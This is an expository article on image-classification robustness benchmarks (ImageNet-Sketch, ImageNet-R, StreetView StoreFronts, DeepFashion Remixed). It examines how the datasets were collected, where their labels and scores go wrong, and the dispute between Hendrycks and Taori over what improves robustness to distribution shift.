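# Rendition and real-world shift datasets for testing what makes image classifiers robust

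## Image classifiers, distribution shift and the rival claims about robustness

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "lighthouse" or "Persian cat". It learns from a large collection of pictures that people have labeled. Researchers call a classifier robust if it keeps its accuracy on pictures that differ from the ones it learned from. Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups built collections of such pictures, including sketches, toys, French storefronts, partly hidden clothes and blurry snapshots. The groups used these collections to test published claims about what makes a classifier robust, and no method they tried helped on every kind of picture.

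### ImageNet

Most of this work starts from ImageNet, a dataset that Jia Deng and colleagues introduced in 2009. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 labeled images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). In research papers, "ImageNet" usually means only the 1,000 categories, or classes, that the organizers of a yearly contest selected. That list has stayed the same since 2012. It comes with 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs (50 per class) and 100,000 test photographs. The organizers keep the test labels private, so most papers report accuracy on the validation photographs and treat them as the test set.

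The organizers searched Flickr and other sites for pictures using the name of each class, in several languages. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each picture showed the object. They kept a picture only if a convincing majority of the workers agreed. Each picture has a single label, and some labels are narrow, such as the 120 that name dog breeds.

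A classifier gives every class a score. Its top-1 error is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, and its top-5 error is the share for which the right class is not among the five highest. Accuracy is 100% minus the error. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) describes top-5 error as the contest's main criterion. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the organizers retired the classification contest. A trained person has an error of about 5% on the same task, so by this measure the problem looked nearly solved.

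### ResNet-50, the common baseline

A residual network, or ResNet, won the contest in 2015. Like its rivals, it is a convolutional neural network, a chain of layers in which the first passes small filters over the image and each later layer does the same to the output of the one before. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called parameters, until the network's scores fit the labels.

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) addressed the problem that adding layers to an ordinary network helped up to a point and then made it worse, even on the training images. Their plain 34-layer network had a top-1 validation error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one by copying it and letting the extra layers pass their input along unchanged, but training failed to find that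 solution. He and colleagues therefore added a shortcut around each small group of layers, which adds the group's input, *x*, to what its layers compute, *F*(*x*), to give an output of *F*(*x*) + *x*. To pass the input along unchanged, training then only has to push *F*(*x*) toward zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had an error of 25.03%.

ResNet-50, the 50-layer version of ResNet, has 25.6 million parameters and classifies about 76% of the validation images correctly. *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) attributes its popularity to the balance between its accuracy and the computation it needs. Researchers then kept using it out of habit. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes an industry speed test that uses ResNet-50 for its image-classification task, and notes how commonly other studies of computing systems used such networks.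 *A Comparative Evaluation of Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks for Melanoma Detection* (2026) still calls it a widely adopted baseline.

A common baseline such as ResNet-50 lets robustness researchers change one thing about the model or its training and compare the two versions on the same pictures. But the name specifies only the architecture (the arrangement of the layers). Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, found that published accuracies for ResNet-50 ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%, and they reached 80.4% by changing only the training procedure. Two papers can therefore report results for "a ResNet-50" that differ by more than the effect being measured in either. Comparing different architectures is harder, because a training procedure that suits one may not suit another.

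### What a distribution shift is

The 50,000 validation photographs stand in for all the pictures that a classifier might later be given, and they can do so only if those pictures come from the same source, which statisticians call a distribution. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model learned from and the images it is tested on. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test images collected like the training images, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test images that differ from them systematically.

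A distribution shift can lower a classifier's accuracy because the classifier may rely on cues that have little to do with the object. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows, which tend to stand on green pasture in photographs. A model can classify many of them correctly by relying on the grass, and this will not show in its test score if the test cows also stand on grass.

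Even a small distribution shift can lower a classifier's accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid any shift by repeating the original collection process step by step, with the same website, photographs from a similar period and the same instructions to the workers. Every model they tested did worse on the 10,000 new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points.

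Their analysis of the loss is worth following, since it separates a shift from two other things that look like one. Write *S* for the old test set and *S′* for the new one, *D* and *D′* for the distributions behind them, and *L* for a model's error on each. Then

$$L_{S'} - L_S = (L_{S'} - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_D) + (L_D - L_S)$$

The first bracket is the effect of chance in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, it is about one percentage point either way, far too small to explain the loss. The last bracket measures how far researchers have tuned their models to the old test set by reusing it for years. If this tuning were the cause, the newest models, which come after the most rounds of it, should have lost the most, but they lost the least. That leaves the middle bracket, the effect of the shift itself. Recht and colleagues also recovered almost exactly the old accuracies by keeping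 only the easiest candidate images, which suggests that the original photographs were a little easier than the new ones.

The size of this effect is debatable. Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced part of the loss to a statistical bias in how the new set was built, and estimated that correcting for it would leave a loss of about 3.6 points.

### The test sets of 2019 and what they could not settle

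Recht's new images, under the name ImageNetV2, were one of four test sets from 2019 that researchers have used ever since:

- ImageNetV2 consists of 10,000 new photographs that repeat ImageNet's own collection process as closely as possible.
- ObjectNet, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), consists of photographs that crowd workers took of objects against random backgrounds, in random rotations and from random viewpoints; *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) counts 50,000 images in 313 categories, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet's.
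- ImageNet-A, from the paper with the cows, consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 ImageNet classes, which its makers kept because ResNet-50 got them wrong.
- ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, consists of ImageNet's validation photographs after software has added one of 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur or fog, at one of five strengths.

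Researchers call ImageNet-C a synthetic shift because it was made by altering existing images with software. The other three are natural shifts, meaning they consist of unmodified images.

Researchers had ample evidence that classifiers lose accuracy on new images, but they agreed much less on what to do about it. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that robustness to image corruption had hardly changed from AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, to ResNets, after adjusting for the newer models' better accuracy on clean images. The ImageNet-A paper, with the same first author, nevertheless called better architectures a promising path to robust models. It reported little benefit from existing methods of data augmentation, in which classifiers are trained on altered copies of the training images. Other researchers held that augmentation was part of the solution.

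Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, blamed the test sets for part of the confusion. Existing sets changed several things at once, such as the year, the camera and the place, without specifying how much each changed. An image in ImageNet-A may be hard because something hides the object, the background is misleading, or the object has an unusual color, and the overall score combines these difficulties. ObjectNet deliberately varies three factors, but in the same photographs. A higher score on such a set does not show which difficulty a method has reduced, or whether the method would help with other difficulties.

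### Four claims about what helps

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four claims from the earlier literature. Each concerns an intervention, meaning a change to a model, its training method or its training data that is supposed to improve robustness.

1. Larger models are more robust. A network with more parameters has room for more features of each class, so its answer should depend less on any single one.
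2. Self-attention makes models more robust. This is a type of layer that relates distant parts of an image to each other, and a classifier that draws on the whole picture should be harder to mislead with one patch of it.
3. Diverse data augmentation makes models more robust. Training on copies with strange colors, textures and distortions should weaken a network's dependence on surface details that a new picture may lack, in particular its texture bias, the tendency to rely on surface texture more than on shape.
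4. Pretraining, which means training first on another and usually larger dataset, makes models more robust. The more varied the pictures in that first round, the less likely it is that a later test picture will be of an unfamiliar kind.

The reasoning behind each claim is plausible, so plausibility doesn't help anyone choose between a bigger network, a new type of layer, simple augmentation of the training images and a huge additional dataset. The papers the team cites in support of three of the four claims (all but augmentation) include earlier work by Hendrycks, so the test was partly a check on his own findings.

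### The dispute between Hendrycks and Taori

The main opposition to the Hendrycks team came from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They worked at UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Google Brain, and the Hendrycks team worked at Berkeley, the University of Chicago and Google. Both teams had safety-critical uses in mind, and both cited systems that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, which had done well in the laboratory but then had problems in clinics.

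Taori and colleagues ran 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 natural and synthetic test conditions to see which interventions had made models more robust. They built no new test set. They argued that a model with higher ordinary accuracy tends to do better on shifted images too, so a better score on those images does not by itself show that an intervention has made the model robust. They wanted to count only the accuracy beyond what the ordinary score predicts, which they named effective robustness. They also argued that success on synthetic shifts may not carry over to natural ones. Synthetic shifts are easy to make and to define exactly, but a classifier in use faces changes in lighting, scenery and type of object that nobody has defined. They held that on natural shifts most interventions add nothing beyond higher ordinary accuracy. The main exception was training on larger and more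 diverse data, and even that did not always work.

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed both claims. They argued that other interventions, especially data augmentation, can improve accuracy on real-world images by more than accuracy on standard tests would predict, and that synthetic tests such as ImageNet-C are a useful guide to real failures.

The two sides disagreed over whether anything other than higher ordinary accuracy or more training data helps on natural shifts. The way each side worded the claim made the dispute sharper. Hendrycks and colleagues, who cite the rival paper under an earlier title, describe it as claiming that interventions "cannot help" with natural shifts. In the later version, Taori and colleagues limit their claim to current interventions and "the natural distribution shifts presently available". A single good counterexample would refute the strong claim but not the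 cautious one, because a new test set with a different outcome would only add to the shifts available.

Either way, the next step was to find more natural shifts, preferably ones where the change is known. Hendrycks and colleagues collected four new datasets for this purpose. For the largest one meant for ImageNet classifiers, they sought out the paintings, cartoons and toys that ImageNet's collectors had tried to exclude.

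## How the sketch and rendition test sets were collected

A rendition depicts an object in a form other than an ordinary photograph, such as a painting, cartoon, toy, tattoo or sketch. Two widely used test sets consist of renditions of ImageNet's classes. A team at Carnegie Mellon University made ImageNet-Sketch in 2019. Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions) a year later, partly from the same drawings.

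### ImageNet-Sketch

In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) wanted to know whether a classifier recognizes an object's overall form or only small patches of color and texture. In their example, a patch of blue water suggests a sea turtle rather than a tortoise. A black-and-white drawing removes most such clues but keeps the object's form.

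The sketch collections that already existed had 7, 125 and 345 classes, and none matched ImageNet's list. Wang and colleagues therefore built a set with the same 1,000 classes and the same size as ImageNet's validation set:

1. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the standard name of each class, and limited the search to black-and-white images.
2. They took 100 results per class.
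3. They deleted irrelevant images by hand, along with images of similar but different classes.
4. Where fewer than 50 images remained in a class, they added flipped and rotated copies.

By their count, this gave 50,000 images, 50 per class. They published the scripts for the search and cleaning on the dataset's page, *ImageNet Sketch*. The copy in the dataset catalog of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, holds 50,889 images, and the team's own results fit the larger number. For one model, they report 6,123 correct answers and an accuracy of 12.04%, which is about right for 50,889 images and too low for 50,000. The difference hardly affects any score, but it means the classes cannot all have exactly 50 images.

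Wang and colleagues stress that they collected new images for ImageNet-Sketch rather than using software to turn the validation photographs into drawings. A filtered photograph keeps the original pose and proportions, whereas people who draw leave out some features and exaggerate others. The earlier *sketchy database* contains elephants with oversized ears, spiders with smiling mouths and animals with stick-figure limbs, which other people can usually still understand. ImageNet-Sketch therefore tests how classifiers handle such omissions and exaggerations as well as the loss of color and texture.

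### Patch-wise adversarial regularization

Wang and colleagues built the set to test a training method they call patch-wise adversarial regularization. An early layer of a convolutional network represents each small patch of an image as a list of numbers. The method attaches a simple side classifier to that layer, which predicts the class of the whole image from the numbers for a single patch. If these predictions are accurate, the later layers can rely on individual patches and may not learn what the whole object looks like. The method therefore trains the early layer to make the side classifier fail, while still training the network as a whole to classify images correctly.

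Write *g*(*x*) for the early layer's output on an image *x*, *g*(*x*)ᵢ for the part that describes patch *i* out of *n*, *f* for the later layers, *h* for the side classifier, and ℓ for the loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the correct class *y*. The main network learns to minimize

$$\ell\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(g(x)_i),\,y\big)$$

averaged over the training images. At the same time, the side classifier learns to minimize the sum on the right. Because of the minus sign, the main network benefits when the side classifier does badly, and λ sets how much this counts. Wang and colleagues used λ = 1 on small datasets but found it too strong for the ImageNet-Sketch experiment unless the network learned in much smaller steps.

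They checked that the method worked as intended on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The side classifier was right on about 20% of ordinary test images before they switched on the penalty and about 15% afterwards. Random guessing would give 10%, so the penalty removed some of the local information but not all of it.

The sketch test used an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet, then trained with the penalty for five more passes over the same photographs. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.04% to 13.06%, and its top-5 from 24.80% to 26.27%. Both versions classified 5,025 images correctly. The original alone got another 1,098 right and the retrained version alone another 1,617, a net gain of 519.

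That is too many to be explained by chance in the choice of sketches. However, Wang and colleagues do not say whether they also trained the original AlexNet for five more passes without the penalty, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Some of the changed answers fit their theory. AlexNet mistook a stethoscope for a hook and an Afghan hound for a mop, and the new version got both right. But the new version also mistook three keyboards for crossword puzzles, which AlexNet had not done.

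The method had improved accuracy much more on PACS, an older benchmark, where it raised AlexNet's accuracy on sketches from 54% to 62.6%. PACS has only seven classes, and the training images for that test included paintings and cartoons as well as photographs. When there were 1,000 classes and only photographs to train on, the gain shrank to one point. Adding extra data augmentation to the method raised accuracy to 14.94%, so the augmentation contributed more than the method had. Wang and colleagues also warn that the penalty may lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, where local patterns can reliably indicate the class.

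### ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted many kinds of rendition. ImageNet's collectors had told their annotators to choose "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", so renditions are a distribution shift for a classifier trained on ImageNet. Such a classifier has learned from more than a thousand photographs of lighthouses but few, if any, cartoons of them. A classifier trained on pictures from across the web may have seen plenty of both.

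The annotators did not follow the instruction perfectly. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled ImageNet's validation photographs and found enough toys, drawings and other imitations to need a "rendition" mark for them. Their annotators repeatedly faced questions such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. Renditions are common in a few classes. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of triceratops, which is extinct, and they left that class out of their set.

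Most of the images in ImageNet-R came from Flickr searches that combined a class name with a type of rendition, such as "lighthouse cartoon". The types included graffiti, embroidery, origami, paintings, sculptures, tattoos, plush objects and video games. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then picked out the images that were renditions of the class, using a modified version of the interface that Recht's team had built for ImageNetV2. Finally, graduate students checked that each remaining image had the correct label and did not fit several labels. The finished set has 30,000 images in 200 classes.

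This check was stricter than the one for ImageNet-Sketch. Wang and colleagues do not say how many people looked at each drawing or how they settled doubtful cases. The ImageNet-R check was also stricter than ImageNet's own in one respect, because the graduate students removed images that show objects from more than one class. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of ImageNet's validation photographs show such a mix, so a model can name something in the picture and still be marked wrong. These images remain in the ordinary photographs that researchers compare ImageNet-R with, which probably makes the difference between the two error rates look slightly smaller than it is.

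### Why 200 classes, and what this does to the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues used only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in ImageNet-R, partly because they wanted a model's mistakes to be egregious. With all 1,000, annotators would have had to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from a drawing of a Norfolk terrier, and many labels would have been little better than guesses. Renditions of some classes, such as radiators, are also much harder to find than renditions of others, such as strawberries.

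The final class list only partly follows the first reason. In the list that Hendrycks and colleagues published, 31 of the 200 classes (15.5%) are dog breeds, compared with 12% in ImageNet as a whole. The two terriers are gone, but the list still has toy and standard poodles, collies and border collies, and whippets and Italian greyhounds. It may be hard to tell from a plush poodle which size of poodle it represents.

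Choosing classes by supply also has a drawback. The things people like to draw, sew and carve may well be the ones with distinctive shapes, such as flamingos and lighthouses. If so, ImageNet-R underestimates how badly a classifier would do on cartoons of things with less distinctive shapes. ImageNet-Sketch does include such classes, but they are probably the ones for which Wang and colleagues found too few drawings and added copies.

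A shorter list of possible answers also raises a model's score, because it leaves fewer wrong classes to choose from. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ordinary validation photographs from the 200 classes of ImageNet-A, a different selection from ImageNet-R's. The model failed to recognize 6.9% of the photographs, with low confidence, in all ten crops when it could choose any of the 1,000 classes, and 2.3% when it had to choose one of the 200.

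For this reason, a score on ImageNet-R is meaningful only when compared with a score on ImageNet-200, a set of ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. ResNet-50 has a top-1 error of 63.9% on ImageNet-R and 7.9% on ImageNet-200, a difference of 56 points. Its error on ordinary photographs of all 1,000 classes is 23.9%. Using that figure instead would reduce the difference to 40 points and make renditions seem much less of a problem. Accuracy on ImageNet-R is also not comparable with accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, where a model chooses among 1,000 classes.

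TensorFlow's copy of ImageNet-R adds to the risk of confusion. Its labels keep their numbers from the full list of 1,000 classes, so a user who takes a model's top answer out of 1,000 will get a lower accuracy than one who first discards the other 800 classes. TensorFlow's catalog also describes the set as containing only images that ResNet-50 models got wrong. This must be a mistake, because Hendrycks and colleagues mention no such filter and their ResNet-50 classified 36.1% of the images correctly. Such a filter would have made the set unfair to ResNet-50, the model that most of their experiments start from.

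### One style or many

ImageNet-Sketch has a single style, so a low score is easier to interpret, but it is also easier to prepare a model for the test. Turning some of the training photographs gray will probably improve a model's accuracy on black-and-white drawings but not do much for its accuracy on images of plush toys. Wang and colleagues raised this concern about a rival method that used partly gray training images and did well on sketches.

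ImageNet-R is harder to prepare for, but its scores are also harder to interpret, because the main result is a single error rate for tattoos, embroidery, toys and everything else. The mix of these depends on what people post on Flickr and how common each class is there. A photograph of a toy fire engine still has depth, shadows and a background, so it is much closer to ImageNet's photographs than a line drawing is. A method could therefore lower the overall error rate by improving a model on toys alone. Hendrycks and colleagues had criticized ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A for a more severe form of this problem, since those datasets change several things at once.

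Both sets probably contain some images of the wrong kind. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) sorted 1,000 images from each of a dozen test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases. Almost every set that was supposed to contain only one kind of image also contained some of another.

### Shared drawings and duplicate images

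Hendrycks and colleagues added the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch to their own collection, ImageNet-R. They left out mirrored copies, completely black images, and the whole "pirate ship" class, for which Wang and colleagues had collected the wrong images. The pirate ship class in ImageNet-R uses other pictures.

With about 50 drawings in each of 199 classes, up to 10,000 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images could come from ImageNet-Sketch. If a new method raised accuracy on these drawings by nine points and had no effect on any other rendition, accuracy on ImageNet-R would rise by up to three points. A paper that reported gains on both datasets would then seem to have two pieces of evidence when it had one. The datasets would be closely related even if they shared no files. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* describes the sketches as semantically a subset of ImageNet-R.

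Because Wang and colleagues added copies of some drawings to ImageNet-Sketch, a model that fails on one drawing may be penalized twice for it. A class with 30 different drawings and 20 copies therefore provides less evidence than its 50 images suggest. Rotated copies also require the model to recognize a drawing that is tilted or upside down. Wang and colleagues do not report how many images are copies. Hendrycks and colleagues list mirrored copies among the images they removed but do not mention rotated ones, so some rotated copies may have ended up in ImageNet-R.

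Accidental duplicates are also possible. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) discusses groups of identical ImageNet photographs in which each copy has a different label. These probably remain because ImageNet's makers removed duplicates only within each class. A search engine can easily return the same drawing for two similar dog breeds, and Wang and colleagues mention no check for this.

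### Wrong labels

The most direct evidence on labels in ImageNet-Sketch comes from an audit of another collection, *ImageNet-Hard* (2023). *ImageNet-Hard* gathered images from several ImageNet test sets and kept those that CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, misclassified in all 324 zoomed versions tested. It then removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. Guo asked one volunteer to check a sample of the remaining images without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer reached a decision on 96 drawings from ImageNet-Sketch and judged 34% of their labels wrong.

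That figure is not the error rate of ImageNet-Sketch as a whole, because models keep failing on images with wrong labels, which makes wrong labels more common among the failures than in the full dataset. Guo measured this effect on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where 11.1% of all validation labels were wrong, but 61% were wrong among the photographs that all 66 classifiers missed.

The audit allows a rough lower estimate of the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-Sketch. Guo drew 600 images at random from ImageNet-Hard's 10,980, and 180 of them were drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. This implies that ImageNet-Hard contains about 3,300 such drawings, or 6% to 7% of ImageNet-Sketch. If a third of them have wrong labels, they alone make up about 2% of ImageNet-Sketch. The error rate among the other 47,000 or so drawings is unknown. The estimate depends on a single volunteer, who missed 4 of 14 wrong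 labels in a control test.

Only eight images in Guo's sample came from ImageNet-R, too few to estimate its error rate. ImageNet-R's two rounds of checking suggest that it has fewer errors than ImageNet-Sketch, but this is an inference, not a measurement. Both sets also inherit the faults of ImageNet's class list, such as overlapping definitions. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of ImageNet's original validation labels incorrect and argue that such problems carry over to test sets built on the same classes.

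### The missing human score

Neither team measured how well people do on its test set. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research from 1988 in which people recognized scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs. But recognizing a scene is easier than naming a breed of dog, and without a human score it is unclear how much of a model's error is avoidable.

Results on other test sets suggest that the human score on renditions could be well below 100%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the best human labeler reached 97.4% when any object present in the picture counted as a correct answer, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). On ImageNet-A-Plus, a relative of ImageNet-A with 200 classes, two people scored only 79.5% and 76.7%. The procedure for that test, described in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), would also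 suit renditions. The two people trained on three photographs per class and had to score at least 90% on ordinary photographs before they could start. They could also look at the training photographs during the test, so they did not need to memorize the class names.

### A checklist for building a similar set

1. Find out what the makers of the training set excluded, and look through a sample of the training images to see whether they succeeded.
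2. Before collecting, ask a few people to tell the chosen classes apart in the new style, and merge or drop the classes that they confuse.
3. Record the style, the source and the search query of every image, and report accuracy for each style separately.
4. Accept smaller classes instead of filling them up with altered copies. To give every class equal weight, average the accuracies of the classes.
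5. Search for duplicates across classes as well as within them, and compare the images with the training set and with older test sets.
6. Have at least two people check the labels of a random sample without seeing any model's answers, and publish the error rate.
7. Train several people on the classes and publish their scores on the finished test.
8. State whether models may choose from all the training classes or only from those in the test, and publish each model's score on ordinary photographs under the same rule.

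## Tests that change one real-world condition at a time

An error rate on ImageNet-R combines many kinds of change, so Hendrycks and colleagues also built two datasets in which they could specify what had changed. StreetView StoreFronts contains photographs of businesses, and DeepFashion Remixed contains photographs of clothes. Both include metadata about each image, such as the year it was taken or how much of a garment is hidden.

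### How the design works

In these tests, the training images and the in-distribution test images all have the same value for each recorded attribute, for example the year 2019, North America and a new camera. Each further test set changes the value of one attribute and keeps the others the same.

Write *E*(*p*, *t*, *c*) for a model's error on test images from place *p*, year *t* and camera *c*, and mark the training values with a zero. The effect of moving to a new place *p*₁ is then

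$$E(p_1, t_0, c_0) - E(p_0, t_0, c_0)$$

The year and the camera are the same in both terms, so neither can explain the difference. But changing a single metadata entry may involve many visible changes. A different country means different buildings, a different language on the signs and probably a different mix of businesses, any of which could explain the difference. The design also leaves out combinations, such as an old camera in a new country, which may cause more errors than the two separate effects would suggest.

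These tests are also less practical than ImageNet-R, on which anyone can run an existing ImageNet classifier. Researchers have to train every model on the dataset's own training images, because only those have the fixed values. The results are therefore about architectures and training methods, and don't show how an already trained, publicly available classifier would perform.

### StreetView StoreFronts

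To build this dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues used an object detection model to cut storefronts out of Google Street View images. They took the type of each business from its Google Maps listing, with help from machine-learning models and human annotators, and merged types that look alike, such as drugstores and pharmacies, leaving 20 classes. The classes include bakeries, car washes, gyms and gas stations, as well as dentists and storage facilities, which may be hard to recognize without reading the sign.

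A "new" camera system took the 200,000 training images in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019. The in-distribution test set has another 10,000 such images. Each of the four shifted test sets changes one condition, using images from 2018, from 2017, from an "old" camera system or from France. The paper describes each shifted set as having 10,000 images, but its table lists 8,195 for the camera set and 9,788 for France. The table also labels the camera set "new", the same as the training set, which is presumably a mistake.

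The team trained a ResNet-50 without extra augmentation and with each of four augmentation methods. Speckle noise adds random grain to the training images, style transfer repaints them in the style of artworks, AugMix blends several simple alterations of each image, and DeepAugment passes the images through a deliberately disrupted neural network. The table gives the error rates in percent.

| Test set | Plain ResNet-50 | With AugMix | With speckle noise | With style transfer | With DeepAugment |
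|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 27.2 | 26.6 | 28.5 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| Year 2018 | 28.3 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Year 2017 | 27.7 | 26.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| Old camera | 28.6 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 31.3 | 31.2 |
| France | 56.7 | 55.4 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 59.1 |

Changing the country roughly doubled the error of every model, while the other changes had little effect. With about 10,000 images in each set, chance alone can move the difference between two of these error rates by about 1.2 points either way. For the plain ResNet-50, the increases for 2017 and 2018 are within that range, and the 1.4-point increase for the old camera is barely outside it. The error was also lower for 2017 than for 2018, although older pictures would be expected to differ more from those of 2019.

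AugMix was the only method that lowered the error in France, by 1.3 points. It also lowered the in-distribution error by 0.6 points, so about half of that gain came with a general improvement. The other three methods made the model worse on every test set. DeepAugment's error rose by 28.6 points between North America and France, slightly less than the 29.5 points for the plain ResNet-50, but only because its error in North America was already higher.

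Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the result to visible differences in the images. French buildings and storefronts looked noticeably different from North American ones, whereas the team found no consistent visible sign of the camera or the year. They suggest that augmentation did not help because it may mainly reduce texture bias, which would not matter much here, or because existing methods may not produce changes as large as a different style of architecture.

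This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. The language of the signs may also matter, even though some training images come from Mexico and Canada and so probably show signs in Spanish and French. The labels may be less accurate in France, or the French set may contain more of the business types that are hard to recognize everywhere. Error rates for each type would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports only totals. The team's remark about cameras and years also weakens the favorable results in the table, because a model's steady accuracy on old and new images is weak evidence of robustness if people cannot find a consistent difference between them.

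### Thirty days to run the tests

Hendrycks and colleagues tested only augmentation on the storefront data, and not larger models, self-attention or pretraining. They say this was because they could keep each copy of the data for only 30 days. Their finding that no method helped much in France therefore covers only four augmentation methods, one architecture and one foreign country.

Other researchers could not run the missing tests. In his doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021) wrote that he and his co-authors were "currently unable to release" the data. The sample pictures in the paper are recreations from the public version of Street View. The team apparently never released the data. Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, stored a copy of the project's introductory page in June 2026. The page links to ImageNet-R and the team's set of blurry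 photographs and offers code for DeepFashion Remixed, but it does not list the storefronts among its resources. Without the images, nobody outside the team can check the labels or find out which businesses in France the models misclassified.

### DeepFashion Remixed

For the second dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues rearranged an existing collection of clothing photographs, DeepFashion2, which Ge and colleagues had published in 2019. It has 13 types of clothing, such as trousers, skirts and long-sleeved tops. Hendrycks and colleagues define the four attributes as follows:

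- Size is how much of the image the garment takes up. It is medium in training and small or large in the shifted test sets.
- Occlusion is how much of the garment is hidden. It is medium in training and either slight (or absent) or heavy in the shifted sets.
- Viewpoint is the position of the camera relative to the garment. According to the text of the paper, the training images show clothes from the side or back, and the shifted sets show them from the front or not worn by anyone.
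- Zoom is how far the camera zoomed in. There is no zoom in training and medium or large zoom in the shifted sets.

The dataset has 48,000 training images, an in-distribution test set and eight shifted test sets. The attributes are not fully separate, because a garment also fills more of the picture when the camera zooms in on it.

A photograph may show a vest and a skirt at once, so the model gives every type of clothing its own score, and a single top answer would not be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore report mean average precision, for which higher is better. To find the average precision for skirts, one sorts all the test images by their skirt score, highest first. At each image that really contains a skirt, one notes what share of the images up to that point contain skirts, and then averages these shares. If there are three skirts, in places 1, 2 and 4, the shares are 1, 1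 and 3/4, and the average precision is about 0.92. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{AP}_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{k \in R_c} P_c(k), \qquad \mathrm{mAP} = \sum_c w_c\,\mathrm{AP}_c$$

Here *N*<sub>c</sub> is the number of images that contain type *c*, *R*<sub>c</sub> is the set of their positions in the sorted list, and *P*<sub>c</sub>(*k*) is the share of the first *k* images that contain *c*. The weights *w*<sub>c</sub> add up to 1, and Basart specifies larger weights for more frequent types of clothing.

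This measure is less reliable for comparing test sets because it depends on how common each type is. If a model sorts the images at random, its average precision for a type roughly equals the share of images that contain it. A test set dominated by a few common types will therefore produce a higher score even if the model has learned nothing. Comparing two models on the same test set is safer than comparing one model's scores on different test sets.

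### What one column did to the average

The plain ResNet-50 scored 77.6 in distribution and averaged 55.1 over the eight shifted sets. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection, raised these scores to 80.8 and 58.3, both the highest in the table.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | With pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 77.6 | 80.8 | 3.2 |
| Small size | 39.4 | 40.0 | 0.6 |
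| Large size | 73.0 | 73.6 | 0.6 |
| Slight or no occlusion | 51.5 | 55.2 | 3.7 |
| Heavy occlusion | 41.2 | 43.0 | 1.8 |
| Not worn | 50.5 | 63.0 | 12.5 |
| "Side/back" | 63.2 | 67.3 | 4.1 |
| Medium zoom | 48.7 | 50.5 | 1.8 |
| Large zoom | 73.3 | 73.9 | 0.6 |
| Average of the eight shifted sets | 55.1 | 58.3 | 3.2 |

The eight gains add up to 25.7 points, and almost half of that comes from clothes that nobody is wearing. Without that set, the average gain is

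$$\frac{25.7 - 12.5}{7} \approx 1.9$$

points instead of 3.2. The full average suggests that pretraining helps as much on shifted images as on familiar ones. Over the other seven sets, it helped noticeably less on the shifted images. One possible reason for the large gain on unworn clothes is that ImageNet-21K contains garments photographed on their own, but the paper does not look into this.

None of the other methods did better. Their shifted averages ranged from 55.3 to 57.3, and their in-distribution scores mostly rose by similar amounts. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method substantially improved the shifted scores beyond what the in-distribution scores would explain. Removing the unworn clothes strengthens this conclusion, since the best result then looks less impressive. The conclusion is close to the position of Taori and colleagues, which Hendrycks and colleagues dispute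 elsewhere in the same paper.

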